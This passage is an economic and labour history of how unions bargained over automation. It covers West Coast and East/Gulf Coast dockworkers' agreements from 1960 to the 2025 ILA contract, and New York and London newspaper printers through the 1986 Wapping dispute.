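The economist Paul Hartman estimated that productivity was about 20% above its 1960 level by 1963 and 32% above it by 1964. Keesling reports that Hartman thought the end of restrictive work rules was the most important cause. The timing supports this view, since containers carried less than half a million tons through these ports in 1960. Fairley's productivity index, with 1960 as 100, reached 239 in 1970 and 562 in 1977. His figures match the employers' tonnage series, which Keesling prints in full.

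| | 1960 | 1965 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.31 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $4.85 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

Up to 1965, labour cost per hour rose almost as fast as tons per hour, so the labour cost of each ton hardly changed. Over the next five years, tons per hour rose by 83% and labour cost per hour by only 31%. Most of the saving went to the employers, or to their customers through lower freight charges. From 1970 to 1977 the two again rose at nearly the same rate, with tons per hour up 134% and hourly labour cost up 124%.

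These figures are a rough guide. Employers had to pay for cranes and new ships out of their savings, so a lower labour cost per ton was not all profit. Keesling warns that the mix of cargo also changed. Some of the work had also moved inland to warehouses, where the hours workers spend packing containers don't appear in the dock's figures.

Estimates of what employers saved under the first agreement vary. Keesling cites a 1966 article that put their net gain at $120 million, while Carlsson gives a saving of about $200 million for shippers and the industry. If the $120 million was what remained after employers paid into the fund, the workers' $29 million was 19% of the total gain, compared with about 15% using Carlsson's figure. Either share would be typical of the ordinary firms that Jäger and colleagues and Kline and colleagues studied, where workers got roughly 10% to 30% of the gains.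 These shares count only the fund, and the men's wages also rose.

Keesling's own estimate for 1960 to 1977 is much larger, about $4.1 billion in labour costs. It assumes that without the agreement every ton would have taken as long to handle in 1977 as in 1960. That is hard to believe, since employers would surely have found some way to use containers within seventeen years.

Some of the early savings came from harder work. Sling loads grew so much that men called them "Bridges loads" in graffiti around the piers. The union complained that employers were raising workloads without buying machines, and in 1963 Bridges demanded that employers be forced to buy the machines. According to the historian Marc Levinson, quoted in Air Freight News, employers had to provide more forklifts and winches in June 1965, after an arbitration. The ban on speed-up eventually helped the men, but they waited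 more than four years for the machines.

### The unspent guarantee

Longshoremen never needed the income guarantee. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and hours worked on the docks rose to 26.7 million in 1966. Average hours never fell below 35 a week, so $13 million was still unused when the agreement ended.

The union decided to share out the fund's money. In December 1966, 8,726 longshoremen received about $1,223 each, a total of $10.7 million. The rest probably went to the clerks, whom the fund also covered. Men qualified if they had been fully registered in June 1960 and were still on the rolls in July 1966.

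The contract that began that July had a bigger fund, $6.9 million a year for five years, but Keesling notes that it no longer guaranteed anyone's income. The money went mainly to older men. Someone who retired at 62 after 25 years' service could collect $13,000, but would lose up to $3,000 of that by working longer. Members in Wilmington (part of the port of Los Angeles), Portland, Seattle and Tacoma voted the contract down, but it passed coastwide.

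The guarantee was badly timed, because it protected the men during a boom and had ended by the time mechanization reduced their hours. By 1970, container traffic had grown to 8.7 million tons, and hours on the docks had fallen 26% from their 1966 peak.

A fixed payment was also a poor bargain. During the 1966 talks, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports, employers had offered half of whatever wages they saved by removing further work rules and unnecessary men. At 1965 productivity, the cargo of 1970 would have taken about 16 million more hours, worth some $114 million at that year's labour cost. The union's $6.9 million was 6% of that. Employers would no doubt have argued that most of the saving came from containers and not from work rules, so they had never offered half of the full $114 million, but even a modest share would have paid more than the fixed sum.

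### The strike of 1971–72

When the contract ran out on 1 July 1971, 15,000 longshoremen closed the West Coast ports in their first coastwide strike in 23 years. They wanted a full week's work or pay, and a raise of a dollar an hour in each of two years. In an article on the strike for the *Journal of Labor and Society*, Travis Johnston describes younger and more radical union members who had never received their "share of the machine".

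The longshoremen also wanted the work of packing and unpacking containers. Members of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' and warehouse workers' union, did much of this in warehouses away from the water. Another dispute concerned "steady men", skilled workers such as crane drivers whom a single company employed regularly instead of taking whomever the union's hiring hall sent. The hall spread work around and kept men loyal to the union, so a permanent crew running the most important machines threatened both the sharing of work and that loyalty.

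The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1974 *Wage Chronology* describes the dispute. In October 1971 President Nixon obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which allows the government to suspend a strike that endangers national health or safety. The men worked through the order's 80 days and a short extension, then walked out again on 17 January 1972. By then the two sides had agreed on a tax on containers but not on how to spend it. Employers wanted it to finance the pay guarantee, and the union wanted it for additional benefits. Nixon asked Congress for a law to impose arbitration, and the two sides settled on 8 February. The ports had been shut for 134 days in all.

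The settlement included:

- a raise of 72 cents an hour in the first year
- a weekly guarantee of 36 hours' pay for Class A men and 18 hours' for Class B men
- a tax of $1 per long ton (2,240 pounds) on containers that anyone outside the ILWU packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

The tax helped pay for the guarantee, as employers had wanted, and they agreed to cover up to $5.2 million a year in total.

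In March 1972 the Pay Board, which ran Nixon's wage controls, cut the agreed raise from 72 cents to 42. Four of the board's five labour members resigned. According to the union, employers accepted that they still owed the other 30 cents, but the board would not let them set it aside for later. The men got the money in June 1974, after the controls had ended and they had stopped work for a day.

The container tax lasted an even shorter time. Companies that used Teamsters to pack containers were not party to the agreement between the ILWU and the employers, and they complained to the federal labour board. In May 1972 a federal judge ruled that the tax was illegal, along with the clause reserving packing near the ports for the ILWU. The union and the employers went back to an older clause on packing, but a judge ruled against that too in June.

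By the employers' figures, the first 100 days of the strike cost the men $45 million in wages and benefits, or about $3,000 each, a third of what a Class A man earned in 1970. Carlsson's view that the final terms differed little from the employers' first offer seems too harsh. The union had rejected an early offer mainly because it lacked job security, and the guarantee the union won outlasted the tax that was supposed to fund it. In 1973 employers backed the guarantee with $6 million a year and again promised to shrink the workforce only through attrition. As in 1960, they could withhold money if the union broke the contract, this time $115,385 a week.

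The dock workforce shrank mostly through attrition. Fairley counts 16,002 registered men in 1960 and 14,381 in 1970, with no layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose count includes clerks and foremen, reports a fall from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. For those who remained, average Class A earnings nearly doubled, from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, while prices rose by more than half.

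The agreement's guarantee protected individual workers but did not keep jobs on San Francisco's waterfront. The city's piers had too little space to store containers, and by the mid-1970s shipping companies had largely abandoned them for Oakland, across the bay, and for ports farther along the coast.

### Automated terminals since 2008

In 2008 the union made a similar trade, accepting the employers' right to build "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" in return for its members getting the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment. The contract wording, as quoted by the Pacific Maritime Association, acknowledges that such terminals will replace some equipment operators and other longshoremen. The union still opposed particular projects, but an arbitrator confirmed the employers' right in 2010, and that right was still in the contract in 2025.

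By 2022, two of the 13 container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach were automated. TraPac had spent $700 million to automate part of its terminal, and Long Beach Container Terminal had spent $1.4 billion to automate fully. Two studies published shortly before the union's contract expired that July had conflicting findings on how the automated terminals affected jobs.

Employers paid for one of the studies of terminal automation, Nacht and Henry's *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022), as the Pacific Maritime Association acknowledges in *Terminal Automation at the Ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach Delivers* (2022). Nacht and Henry found that paid hours at the two automated terminals rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals nearby. They conclude that automation created work.

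The union's longshore division paid for the other study, *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns 2022), which estimates that automation eliminated 572 full-time-equivalent jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021. Flaming told Transport Topics that the union had no say in the content (*Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*). The article also puts the annual loss at 535,848 hours and $41.8 million in wages. Those hours are hard to reconcile with the job count, because they come to only 937 per job, about half a normal working year.

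Both studies could be right about the direction of the change in hours, because they use different baselines. Nacht and Henry compare hours in 2021 with hours in 2015, when the terminals handled less than half as many containers. Flaming and Burns compare actual hours with the hours the same cargo would have needed without automation. By the employers' own numbers, hours per container fell by more than a third, so a terminal without automation would have needed many more workers to handle that much cargo.

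Neither study can determine how much cargo the two terminals would have attracted without automation. The extra hours are a real gain for the union if the terminals' speed brought in ships that would otherwise have gone to another coast or to Canada, but if it drew ships from a neighboring terminal, members there lost some of the work. Nacht and Henry also leave out mechanics, an odd omission in a study of how automation affected the union's members, because maintenance was the work the union had bargained for in 2008.

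California's legislature ordered a less partisan study, which a state agency commissioned from the UCLA Labor Center (2023). A panel with members from the union, the employers and both ports guided the research. According to the UCLA Labor Center, the panel members generally agreed that the ports faced growing competition for cargo. The Center also noted that a fourth terminal was reportedly planning to automate.

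No union dockworker was out of a job because of automation in 2020 or 2021, according to Michigan Public (2022), which credits guaranteed base wages and a surge in cargo. The guarantee now covers up to 40 hours a week. Nacht and Henry say it applies whatever the reason for the lack of work, so it no longer excludes trade slumps. It still covers only registered workers who meet its conditions. If automation did remove 572 jobs, most of the people who would have filled them had probably not yet joined the union.

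## The East and Gulf Coast docks from container royalties to the 2025 contract

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). The western union sold its work rules for a fixed sum, whereas the ILA first refused to handle containers and then made employers pay for each ton of cargo inside them. Employers still pay that charge and have agreed not to build fully automated terminals before October 2030.

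### From refusal to royalty

In late 1958, ILA members in New York refused to handle containers packed off the pier by workers outside the union. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), the port's employers secured a truce by promising that no jobs would be lost to containers before the contract expired. In return, the ILA agreed to handle containers for companies that were already using them on 12 November.

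The promise lasted less than a year. In 1959 employers accepted in principle that regular men deserved compensation for lost work, but they wanted unrestricted use of containers and sole control over the size of the workforce. About 70,000 dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck that October, and a court ordered them back a week later. The union then proposed a royalty. The December contract kept the existing gangs and left the two sides to negotiate over containers packed away from the pier, with arbitration if they failed to agree.

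They failed, and a three-man board set the royalty in November 1960. The award survives as an appendix to the *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines and terminal operators. It set the royalty at 35 cents a ton on conventional ships, 70 cents on partly converted ones, and $1 on ships with more than two hatches or 40% of their cargo space fitted for containers. The royalty applied only to containers that people outside the ILA had packed or unpacked. The union's member of the board voted against the rates, and the employers' member voted against backdating them to July.

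From October 1961, either side could ask for new rates if containers' effect on jobs had changed substantially. The ILA did not use this right in the 1962 talks. The top rate is still $1, although consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1960. The union made up some of the lost value by winning further charges.

| Charge | Rate per ton, 2024–30 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First royalty (1960) | $1.00 | Cash payments to workers |
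| Second royalty (1971) | $1.00 | Health care |
| Third royalty (1977) | $1.00 | Cash payments to workers |
| Fourth royalty | $1.50 | Health care |
| Fifth royalty | $0.85 | Local health, vacation and holiday funds |
| Container freight stations | $0.25 | Packing stations that use ILA labour, and training |
| Total | $5.60 | |

On a container holding 20 tons of cargo, the total comes to $112.

A royalty grows with the traffic that displaces the workers, while Pacific employers paid the western union a fixed amount. If they had instead paid a dollar on every ton of containerised cargo, they would have owed less than $500,000 in 1960, when they had agreed to pay $5 million a year, but $8.7 million in 1970, when they paid $6.9 million. Compared with a royalty, the fixed payment favoured men about to retire over those with decades left to work.

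Royalties are vulnerable because ships can avoid them by going elsewhere. In 2015 the ILA and the employers cut the combined charge on Caribbean trade at ports in Florida and along the Gulf from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents. They acknowledged that the full charge made it harder for shipping lines using ILA labour to compete on those routes.

### Smaller gangs for a guaranteed income

New York's dock workforce had halved before containers had much effect. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Tenth Annual Report 1963-1964* counts over 51,000 men in 1953 and 24,605 in June 1964. The Commission attributed the fall to its policy of striking off men who seldom worked. Average yearly income rose from $2,356 to $5,236 over roughly the same period, although the hourly rate rose only 44%. The Commission was praising its own programme, but the Labor Department also credited changes in hiring.

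Employers next wanted to shrink the standard gang of 20 men for ordinary cargo. The dispute closed the ports for 39 days in 1962 and 1963, and the settlement included a Labor Department study of how the docks used their workers. Stowe directed the study and describes its New York findings in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*. All 20 men were busy only when the men on the dock had to sort cargo as it came off the ship. Otherwise, two of the eight men on the dock could do all the work there. At most piers, employers could move four of the other six into the hold, which left two idle, but at some piers they were not allowed to, and all six were idle. In parts of the port, an employer with a single car to load had to hire an automobile checker for eight hours and could give him no other work. Stowe concluded that rigid assignments were as much of a problem as the size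 of the gang.

In September 1964 a federal panel recommended cutting the longshore gang to 17 men, but its members disagreed about compensation. Two proposed assuring the men 75% of their past earnings and studying a guaranteed wage later. The third, Theodore Kheel, wanted a guarantee of 1,600 hours' pay a year for everyone attached to the industry. In a statement to a presidential board of inquiry, the International Longshoremen's Association (1964) backed Kheel and refused to consider any job cuts without a guaranteed wage. It objected that 75% would do little for men with low earnings, and that the period used to measure past earnings included long closures at many piers. A flat guarantee also made it easier to keep the union together, because its members had very different incomes.

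The deal followed Kheel's version, which cut New York's gangs to 18 men in April 1966 and 17 in October 1967. Employers also gained the right to move clerks and checkers between tasks and to eliminate 250 checking jobs through attrition. Members rejected these terms on 8 January 1965 and went on strike. Union leaders blamed confusion about the deal, held meetings to explain it, and won a second vote in New York on 28 January. In the South Atlantic and western Gulf ports, where many employers had been free to use gangs of any size, the union won a new minimum of 16 men.

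The guarantee began in April 1966. A New York longshoreman qualified if employers had paid him for at least 700 hours in the previous year. He was guaranteed pay for 1,600 hours a year, or $5,664 at the basic rate of $3.54 an hour that took effect that October. A man who found only 1,000 hours of work at that rate would get the remaining $2,124 from the guarantee, less any holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefit. He lost eight hours of the guarantee for each day he refused work or failed to report.

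| Port | Hours guaranteed from 1966 | Hours guaranteed after the 1969 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1,600 | 2,080 |
| Philadelphia | 1,300, then 1,500 from 1967 | 1,800 |
| Boston | Agreed, with details left for later | 2,080 |
| Baltimore | None | 1,800 |
| Hampton Roads, Virginia | None | 1,600, then 1,700 from 1970 |

The 700-hour test left out casual workers, who made up 17% of New York's dock workforce in 1961–62 and about half of Philadelphia's. Employers who guarantee incomes also have good reason to limit the number of workers, and in the New York settlement the two sides agreed to seek to have the port's register closed to newcomers. Boston's guarantee excluded anyone hired after 1 October 1968.

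Employers paid for the guarantee, but a stable source of money was hard to find. Dock benefits had traditionally relied on a contribution for each hour worked, so a machine that cut hours also cut the money for the men it displaced. The ILA pointed this out in 1964. In 1968 its president demanded either the work of packing containers or a royalty large enough to support pensions and welfare.

Royalties and similar charges on cargo solved the problem because they brought in more money as containers spread. *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012) reports that a tax on containers was still financing payments in 2005 to New York longshoremen "ostensibly displaced" by containers. Few of the men on the docks in 2005 could have lost work to the first containers, so the word "ostensibly" is fair. The New York Shipping Association's *Collective Bargaining Agreement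 for the Port of New York and New Jersey* for 2004 to 2010 still included an income guarantee and a section on controlling its cost.

New York's guarantee lasted about forty years. Employers there had promised dockworkers pay for a set number of hours, so they owed more as containers eliminated work. The first West Coast guarantee was limited to the money in its fund.

### The Rules on Containers

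Containers took work away from the docks, and much of it moved to warehouses, where lower-paid workers packed and unpacked the containers. In 1968 the ILA demanded the exclusive right to do this work, except for containers bearing a manufacturer's label. Employers offered New York's dockworkers the work on containers that held several customers' goods, if those containers were packed within 50 miles of the port. The union refused, mainly because freight companies near other ports could still pack containers themselves and ship them through New York. About 46,000 workers walked out on 20 December. On 10 January employers agreed to a clause that also protected the other ports, but the New York strike continued until mid-February while the union sought settlements elsewhere.

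The resulting Rules on Containers applied to containers that shipping lines owned or leased. If one was going to be packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, ILA members had to do the work at the pier instead. Cargo owners were exempt, so a manufacturer could still fill a container with its own goods. The penalty for a shipping line that broke the rules eventually became $1,000 per container.

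Trucking and warehouse companies complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law. A union may bargain to preserve its members' own work, but it may not pressure their employer in order to take work from people at other companies. The outcome therefore depended on what counted as the longshoremen's own work. The Board focused on packing in inland warehouses, which longshoremen had never done, and ruled against the union.

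In *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980), the Supreme Court said that the Board should have started with the work longshoremen did before containers, when they moved loose cargo piece by piece between the pier and the ship, and asked whether the rules were an attempt to preserve that work. The Court sent the case back, and in 1985, in a second case with the same name, it upheld the rules. It ruled that a union could try to preserve work that a new technology had made unnecessary, and that harm to truckers and warehouse workers did not make the agreement illegal if the union's aim was to protect its own members' jobs.

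The victory under labour law was brief. In 1987 the federal regulator of ocean shipping found that the rules violated shipping law by discriminating unfairly between the shipping lines' customers, and an appeals court agreed the following year.

The current USMX contract still includes some of the Rules on Containers, but not Rules 1 and 2, which divided the packing work. Elsewhere the two sides agree that "any chance of reacquiring" that work would require trained workers, locally competitive pay and no restrictive rules. The 25-cent charge in the table above helps subsidise packing stations that use ILA labour so that they can compete. The ILA lost most of the packing work but kept the royalty, which employers owe on cargo packed by other workers.

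### Comparing the two coasts

Fairley, the western union's research director, counted 27,998 dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts in 1960 and 18,197 in 1970, a fall of 35%. His count for the Pacific fell by only 10%. The western agreement seems to have saved more jobs by these figures, but the comparison has two serious problems.

Growing trade preserved far more work in the Pacific ports than any clause in the contract could have. By the western employers' figures, cargo doubled from about 20 million tons in 1960 to 40 million in 1970, while hours worked fell by 17% from 23.8 million. At 1970 productivity, handling 20 million tons would have taken about 10 million hours, 58% fewer than in 1960.

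New York had no comparable boom, at least in the early years. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor reported record traffic of 157.7 million tons in 1963, but this was only about 63,000 tons above the 1956 record. The total is a crude guide to how much work longshoremen had, because it included all waterborne trade, much of which gave them little work.

The eastern job count is also doubtful. Stowe gives 27,134 dockworkers for New York alone in 1961–62, and some 50,000 ILA members struck on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts in 1962. Fairley's figure of 27,998 must therefore cover a narrower group, perhaps only New York. If so, part of the later fall in the count may have come from the continued removal of casual workers from the port's register rather than from containers.

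Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. The agreement surely helped, but so did the ports' position facing Asia, the source of much of the later growth in American imports.

In the contract year that began in October 1969, New York's income guarantee was worth $8,840 at the basic rate. The average Class A man on the Pacific coast earned $8,626 in 1970. A New York longshoreman who reported every day and found no work was thus entitled to slightly more than his western counterpart earned by working. Western longshoremen had no guarantee, and they went on strike for one in 1971.

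### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

The ILA struck again on 1 October 2024, when its contract expired. After three days the two sides agreed on wages and extended the contract to 15 January 2025 to settle the remaining issues, as gCaptain's *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos as Dockworkers Seal Landmark* recounts. Automation was the hardest issue, and they reached a deal on 8 January. Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of the votes were in favour. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

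The top hourly wage rises by 62%, from $39 to $63, in six steps, of which the first three are the largest. It has been $54 since October 2026. New workers now start at $30 and reach the top rate after four years if they work at least 800 hours in each. A Journal of Commerce analysis published by S&P Global put the added labour cost at $4.95 billion through 2030. The estimate was based on hours on these docks continuing to grow by 4.3% a year, as they had since 2013. When hours grow that fast, employers give up little by making promises about jobs, as was the case on the Pacific coast in the 1960s.

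The union also announced the return of "full container royalty funds". Under the contract, workers in each port receive all the money the first and third royalties raise there, minus the collection fund's expenses. The second and fourth royalties go to the health plan. Workers therefore get $2 of the $5.60 per ton in cash, although most of the rest pays for benefits they would otherwise have to bargain for.

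The automation clause bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment until the contract ends on 30 September 2030. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so the ban does not cover a machine that needs a person for even part of its work. A separate clause bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

Semi-automated cranes in the storage yard were the main point of compromise. Employers may install more rail-mounted and rubber-tired cranes and have people operate them remotely, but an ILA member must control the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo when the crane serves ships or trucks. When a terminal serves ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator per crane. Without that rule, one person could supervise several cranes. When the terminal serves only ships, local negotiators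 set the number, which could be lower, but both national organisations must approve it.

The two sides have described this compromise in different terms. The International Longshoremen's Association says it won "full protection against automation". According to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted*, a law firm's summary, the joint announcement in January 2025 called the deal a win for both sides and presented semi-automated cranes as a way to modernise the ports and create jobs.

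The contract protects members strongly against full automation but much less against partial automation, so neither description fits it completely. It ties new cranes to operators but sets no target for new jobs, and the two sides have so far committed only to developing a system for checking how many jobs technology creates.

The union can delay most new technology but cannot block it. An employer must give notice before buying the equipment and then bargain locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. The process takes about seven months plus the hearing. An employer that breaks the technology rules owes $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the ILA may withhold labour despite the contract's ban on strikes.

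Clerks have the broadest protection. Employers may not use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for clerical work, which includes planning how to load a ship and recording containers as they pass through the gate. Clerks must also check each container in real time as it enters or leaves, not from a recording. If technology makes it possible to do dock work elsewhere, the employer must keep that work in the port area with ILA workers, so a terminal cannot move its remote operators to a cheaper city.

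Employers have reason to take clerks seriously. Levinson recalls that a 2012 strike by a few hundred clerks at Los Angeles and Long Beach affected about $1 billion of trade a day, because thousands of dockworkers honoured their picket lines. The ILA's contract also recognises its members' right not to cross a genuine picket line.

A similar threat arose in November 2026, again on the West Coast and outside the ILA contract. About 250 watchmen who control the gates at Los Angeles and Long Beach were negotiating a new contract with help from federal mediators. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the employers' estimate that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, although the watchmen make up only 2% of the ports' workforce.

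## Newspaper printers in New York and London

New York's newspaper printers once had a contract that kept computers out of their work, like the one the ILA's clerks have now. They gave up that protection in 1974 in exchange for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 of them. Production workers on London's national papers turned down a similar trade. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch, who owned four of those papers, dismissed some 5,500 strikers in a single day and went on publishing.

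### Hot metal and cold type

Until the 1970s, most newspaper printers set type on a Linotype, a keyboard-operated machine that cast type from molten metal one line at a time. Others corrected proofs and fitted the metal into pages. The apprenticeship took six years, according to *Cold Type*, Hochwald's (1988) study of New York's newspaper workers. With computer typesetting, or "cold type", a reporter or typist entered the story at a terminal, the computer produced finished columns, and someone pasted them onto a page. The New York Times retrained its printers in eight weeks, and they told Hochwald, with some scorn, that their instructors were "typists".

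A stoppage hurts a daily newspaper more than it hurts most businesses because it has no stock to sell. Monday's paper won't sell on Wednesday, and advertisers won't pay for a page that never appeared. In the bargaining rule, a publisher's fallback is close to zero unless it has insurance or another way to get the paper out.

Publishers were looking for ways to produce newspapers without printers long before computers. Time's *Manhattan Project* describes a rehearsal in which the New York Times hired 350 typists and other extra staff, at about $20,000 a week, and printed a few hundred copies of a 48-page edition made without printers.

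Local 6, the New York branch of the International Typographical Union, used the printers' position to run the composing room, where they set the type. According to *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021), the foremen belonged to the union, seniority decided who did what, and a printer with a regular job could hire his own substitute whenever he liked. Printers could also insist on resetting any advertisement or table that arrived already set by an outside shop, which cost the publishers $1.2 million a year.

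### The 114-day strike and the veto

In the early 1960s the publishers wanted to run Linotypes from punched paper tape. The tape could come from outside the building, and the machines needed nobody at the keys. Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) reports that the publishers offered a raise of $9.20 a week and asked for the right to set stock-market tables from tape supplied by the news agencies. Bertram Powers, Local 6's president, was still asking for $38 when the deadline passed on 8 December 1962. He called a strike at four papers he thought could afford it, and four others locked their workers out.

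Both sides had arranged financial support, so neither had to hurry to reach a deal, and the strike lasted 114 days. Every paper except the Daily News had strike insurance. The printers drew generous strike pay, and in February members of the national union voted by 62,913 to 21,869 to give up 3% of their earnings to keep funding it.

The ten unions at the papers stayed united despite considerable resentment over the printers' strike pay. Harry Van Arsdale, whose electricians' union had only about 150 members there, pushed hard for unity. When the publishers hinted that they might print without Local 6, the city's labour council sent 25,000 people to circle the Times building.

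The settlement raised wages, strictly limited the use of tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings. But the printers soon had fewer employers, as four of the city's seven dailies closed. Television was already taking the papers' advertising and several were in poor health, though losing almost four months' sales must have hurt them too. The writer Tom Wolfe, then a reporter at the Herald Tribune, oversimplifies when he blames the union for killing the four papers.

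In 1965 Local 6 went further and won a veto over automation machinery. Time reported that Theodore Kheel, the mediator who had also backed a guaranteed wage for New York's dockworkers, called it "a confession of failure" by the publishers. The Newspaper Guild, which represented reporters and office staff, struck the Times for the same right that year and didn't get it.

Local 6 was willing to accept new machines in return for payment. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, Powers asked for half of the wage savings, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. Under the bargaining rule, two sides of equal weight would each get half. The Post's owner, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while the paper was short of money, and she got rid of the computer.

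### Jobs for life

On 28 July 1974 Local 6 approved an eleven-year contract with the Times and the Daily News by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The papers could automate as they liked, drop old work rules, ignore seniority in assigning and retraining printers, and shrink the workforce by attrition. In return they guaranteed lifetime employment to all regular printers and full-time substitutes. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 people with the guarantee, 810 of them at the Times. Freeman rounds this to 1,800.

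The papers also offered $2,500 to any printer who agreed to retire, and gave each printer six months of paid leave. The bonus was small compared with a guaranteed wage, so it probably persuaded few printers who weren't already about to leave. The publishers refused to shorten the working week, which would have spread the remaining work around, because they feared the other unions would ask for the same.

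Powers had won this from a weak position. That May, the Daily News showed it could print two million papers a day without its printers, according to an account excerpted by History of Information. Freeman says the dispute began as a slowdown and that management then locked the printers out for 18 days. The newspaper unions were also no longer united by then.

The publishers agreed to the guarantee partly because the Times was not yet ready to print without the printers. It had 160 Linotypes and used them until July 1978, so it needed people who could run them for four more years. The guarantee also cost less than it might seem to, because most of the printers who struck in 1962 were in their 40s, and by 1974 many would have been ten or fifteen years from retirement. The alternative was another long fight with a union that had shown it could shut the city's papers for months.

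The contract protected the printers' pay but did not preserve their trade. Freeman writes that the composing rooms were "ghost towns" within a few years. Hochwald found that the Times had more men than work, and that squabbling had replaced the long arguments about politics and the union. The new computer jobs went to Guild members or non-union workers. A merger with the Guild might have given the typographers a place in the industry's future, but their executive board rejected it in 1981 after years of delay. The union eventually survived by merging into the much larger Communications Workers of America.

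### The guarantee in bankruptcy court

The printers' lifetime job guarantees depended on the Daily News staying in business. In December 1991 the paper, which had lost more than $100 million in ten years, filed for bankruptcy. It still employed 167 printers with guarantees, whose average age was 58½. The bankruptcy judge, Brozman (1992), noted in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* that they cost $9.3 million a year, more than the whole paper was expected to lose in 1992. The union admitted that 108 people could do the work, the company said 95, and a consultant said 67 if other departments took over some tasks.

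The 1974 contract obliged any buyer of the paper to honour the guarantee, but no buyer would. The property developer Mortimer Zuckerman offered to keep 80 printers at first and 15 in the end. The union was willing to give up the guarantee, but wanted 100 jobs at first, 40 in the end and payments for early retirement. Brozman let the company discard the contract. McKenna disagreed in *New York Typographical Union No. 6 v. Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992), because Zuckerman had withdrawn an early-retirement offer the night before the hearing, leaving the union no time to respond.

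The Second Circuit appeals court sided with Brozman in *In Re Maxwell Newspapers, Inc* (1992). The union asked what such guarantees mean if courts don't enforce them, and the court found no convincing answer "except perhaps that nothing is forever today". But it held the company to its latest offers, including early retirement. The package was worth about $30 million, or roughly $180,000 for each printer, although much of that was wages for future work.

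By then the guarantee had lasted 18 years, long enough for most of the people it covered to retire or leave. It failed the youngest of the 1974 printers, who had been about 40 when they gave up their veto. New York's dockworkers had a safer guarantee because charges on the whole port's cargo funded it.

### A secret plant in east London

Two unions controlled production on Britain's national papers. The National Graphical Association (NGA), a craft union, was the smaller, while SOGAT represented most of the clerical and semi-skilled staff and many skilled printers. At Murdoch's News International, the unions decided how many people worked each shift and chose the only applicant the company could hire for each vacancy. Blissett's *Fatally Divided*, based on interviews with union officers and managers, is the fullest account of how the unions lost this control.

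In 1979 the production workers at Times Newspapers won a year-long dispute over staffing cuts and a plan to let journalists type their stories directly into the computer system. The owner settled so that he could sell the papers to Murdoch. The victory made SOGAT's workplace leaders very confident. When the national union proposed more flexible working in return for job security, much as Local 6 had done, the workplace leaders refused to apply it.

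Murdoch was meanwhile equipping a plant at Wapping, in east London. The company said the plant was for a new paper, the London Post, and for printing some existing titles. In June 1985 maintenance workers who had heard otherwise called a meeting to share their evidence, but none of the production workers' leaders came. The company then assured the unions that nothing was going on. The electricians' union, the EETPU, gave the same assurance, saying its members at Wapping were only installing and testing equipment, while it was negotiating to supply the plant's workforce.

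In early September somebody smuggled out a dummy copy of The Sun, printed at Wapping. It proved that the electricians were running the presses, yet The Sun's printers did not strike. One branch's leaders called for a 24-hour stoppage and lost the vote by 520 to 306.

Later that month Murdoch said he wanted an agreement by Christmas. His company then demanded an end to the closed shop (the rule that only union members could be hired), a ban on strikes, legally binding contracts and full control of staffing. Members of all the unions rejected these demands but offered more flexibility. The EETPU's national leaders accepted the company's terms in December. On 23 January 1986 Murdoch told the print unions that there would be at least 4,000 redundancies. *The Wapping Dispute*, an account by the TUC, Britain's union federation, says the new technology would have put 90% of the printers out of work.

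The strike began the next day. SOGAT members had voted for it by 3,534 to 52, and NGA members by 843 to 117. On 25 January the company dismissed every striker. Its lawyers had advised that under the Employment Act of 1982 it could avoid redundancy pay if it dismissed everyone on strike. Blissett gives the number as 5,500, while Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)* says nearly 6,000 people had walked out.

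### Pickets, wholesalers and the courts

Murdoch could now produce his papers without the strikers, so they tried to stop the papers from reaching the shops. He had partly foreseen this and moved distribution from the railways to lorries run by the haulage company TNT, because the rail unions had promised to help the strikers. In the first weeks, mass pickets at Wapping still delayed the lorries enough that many papers missed the newsagents' deliveries. Murdoch appealed to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and the police began sealing off roads to get the lorries out. On 3 May mounted officers charged a demonstration of more than 12,000 people, and over 250 were injured.

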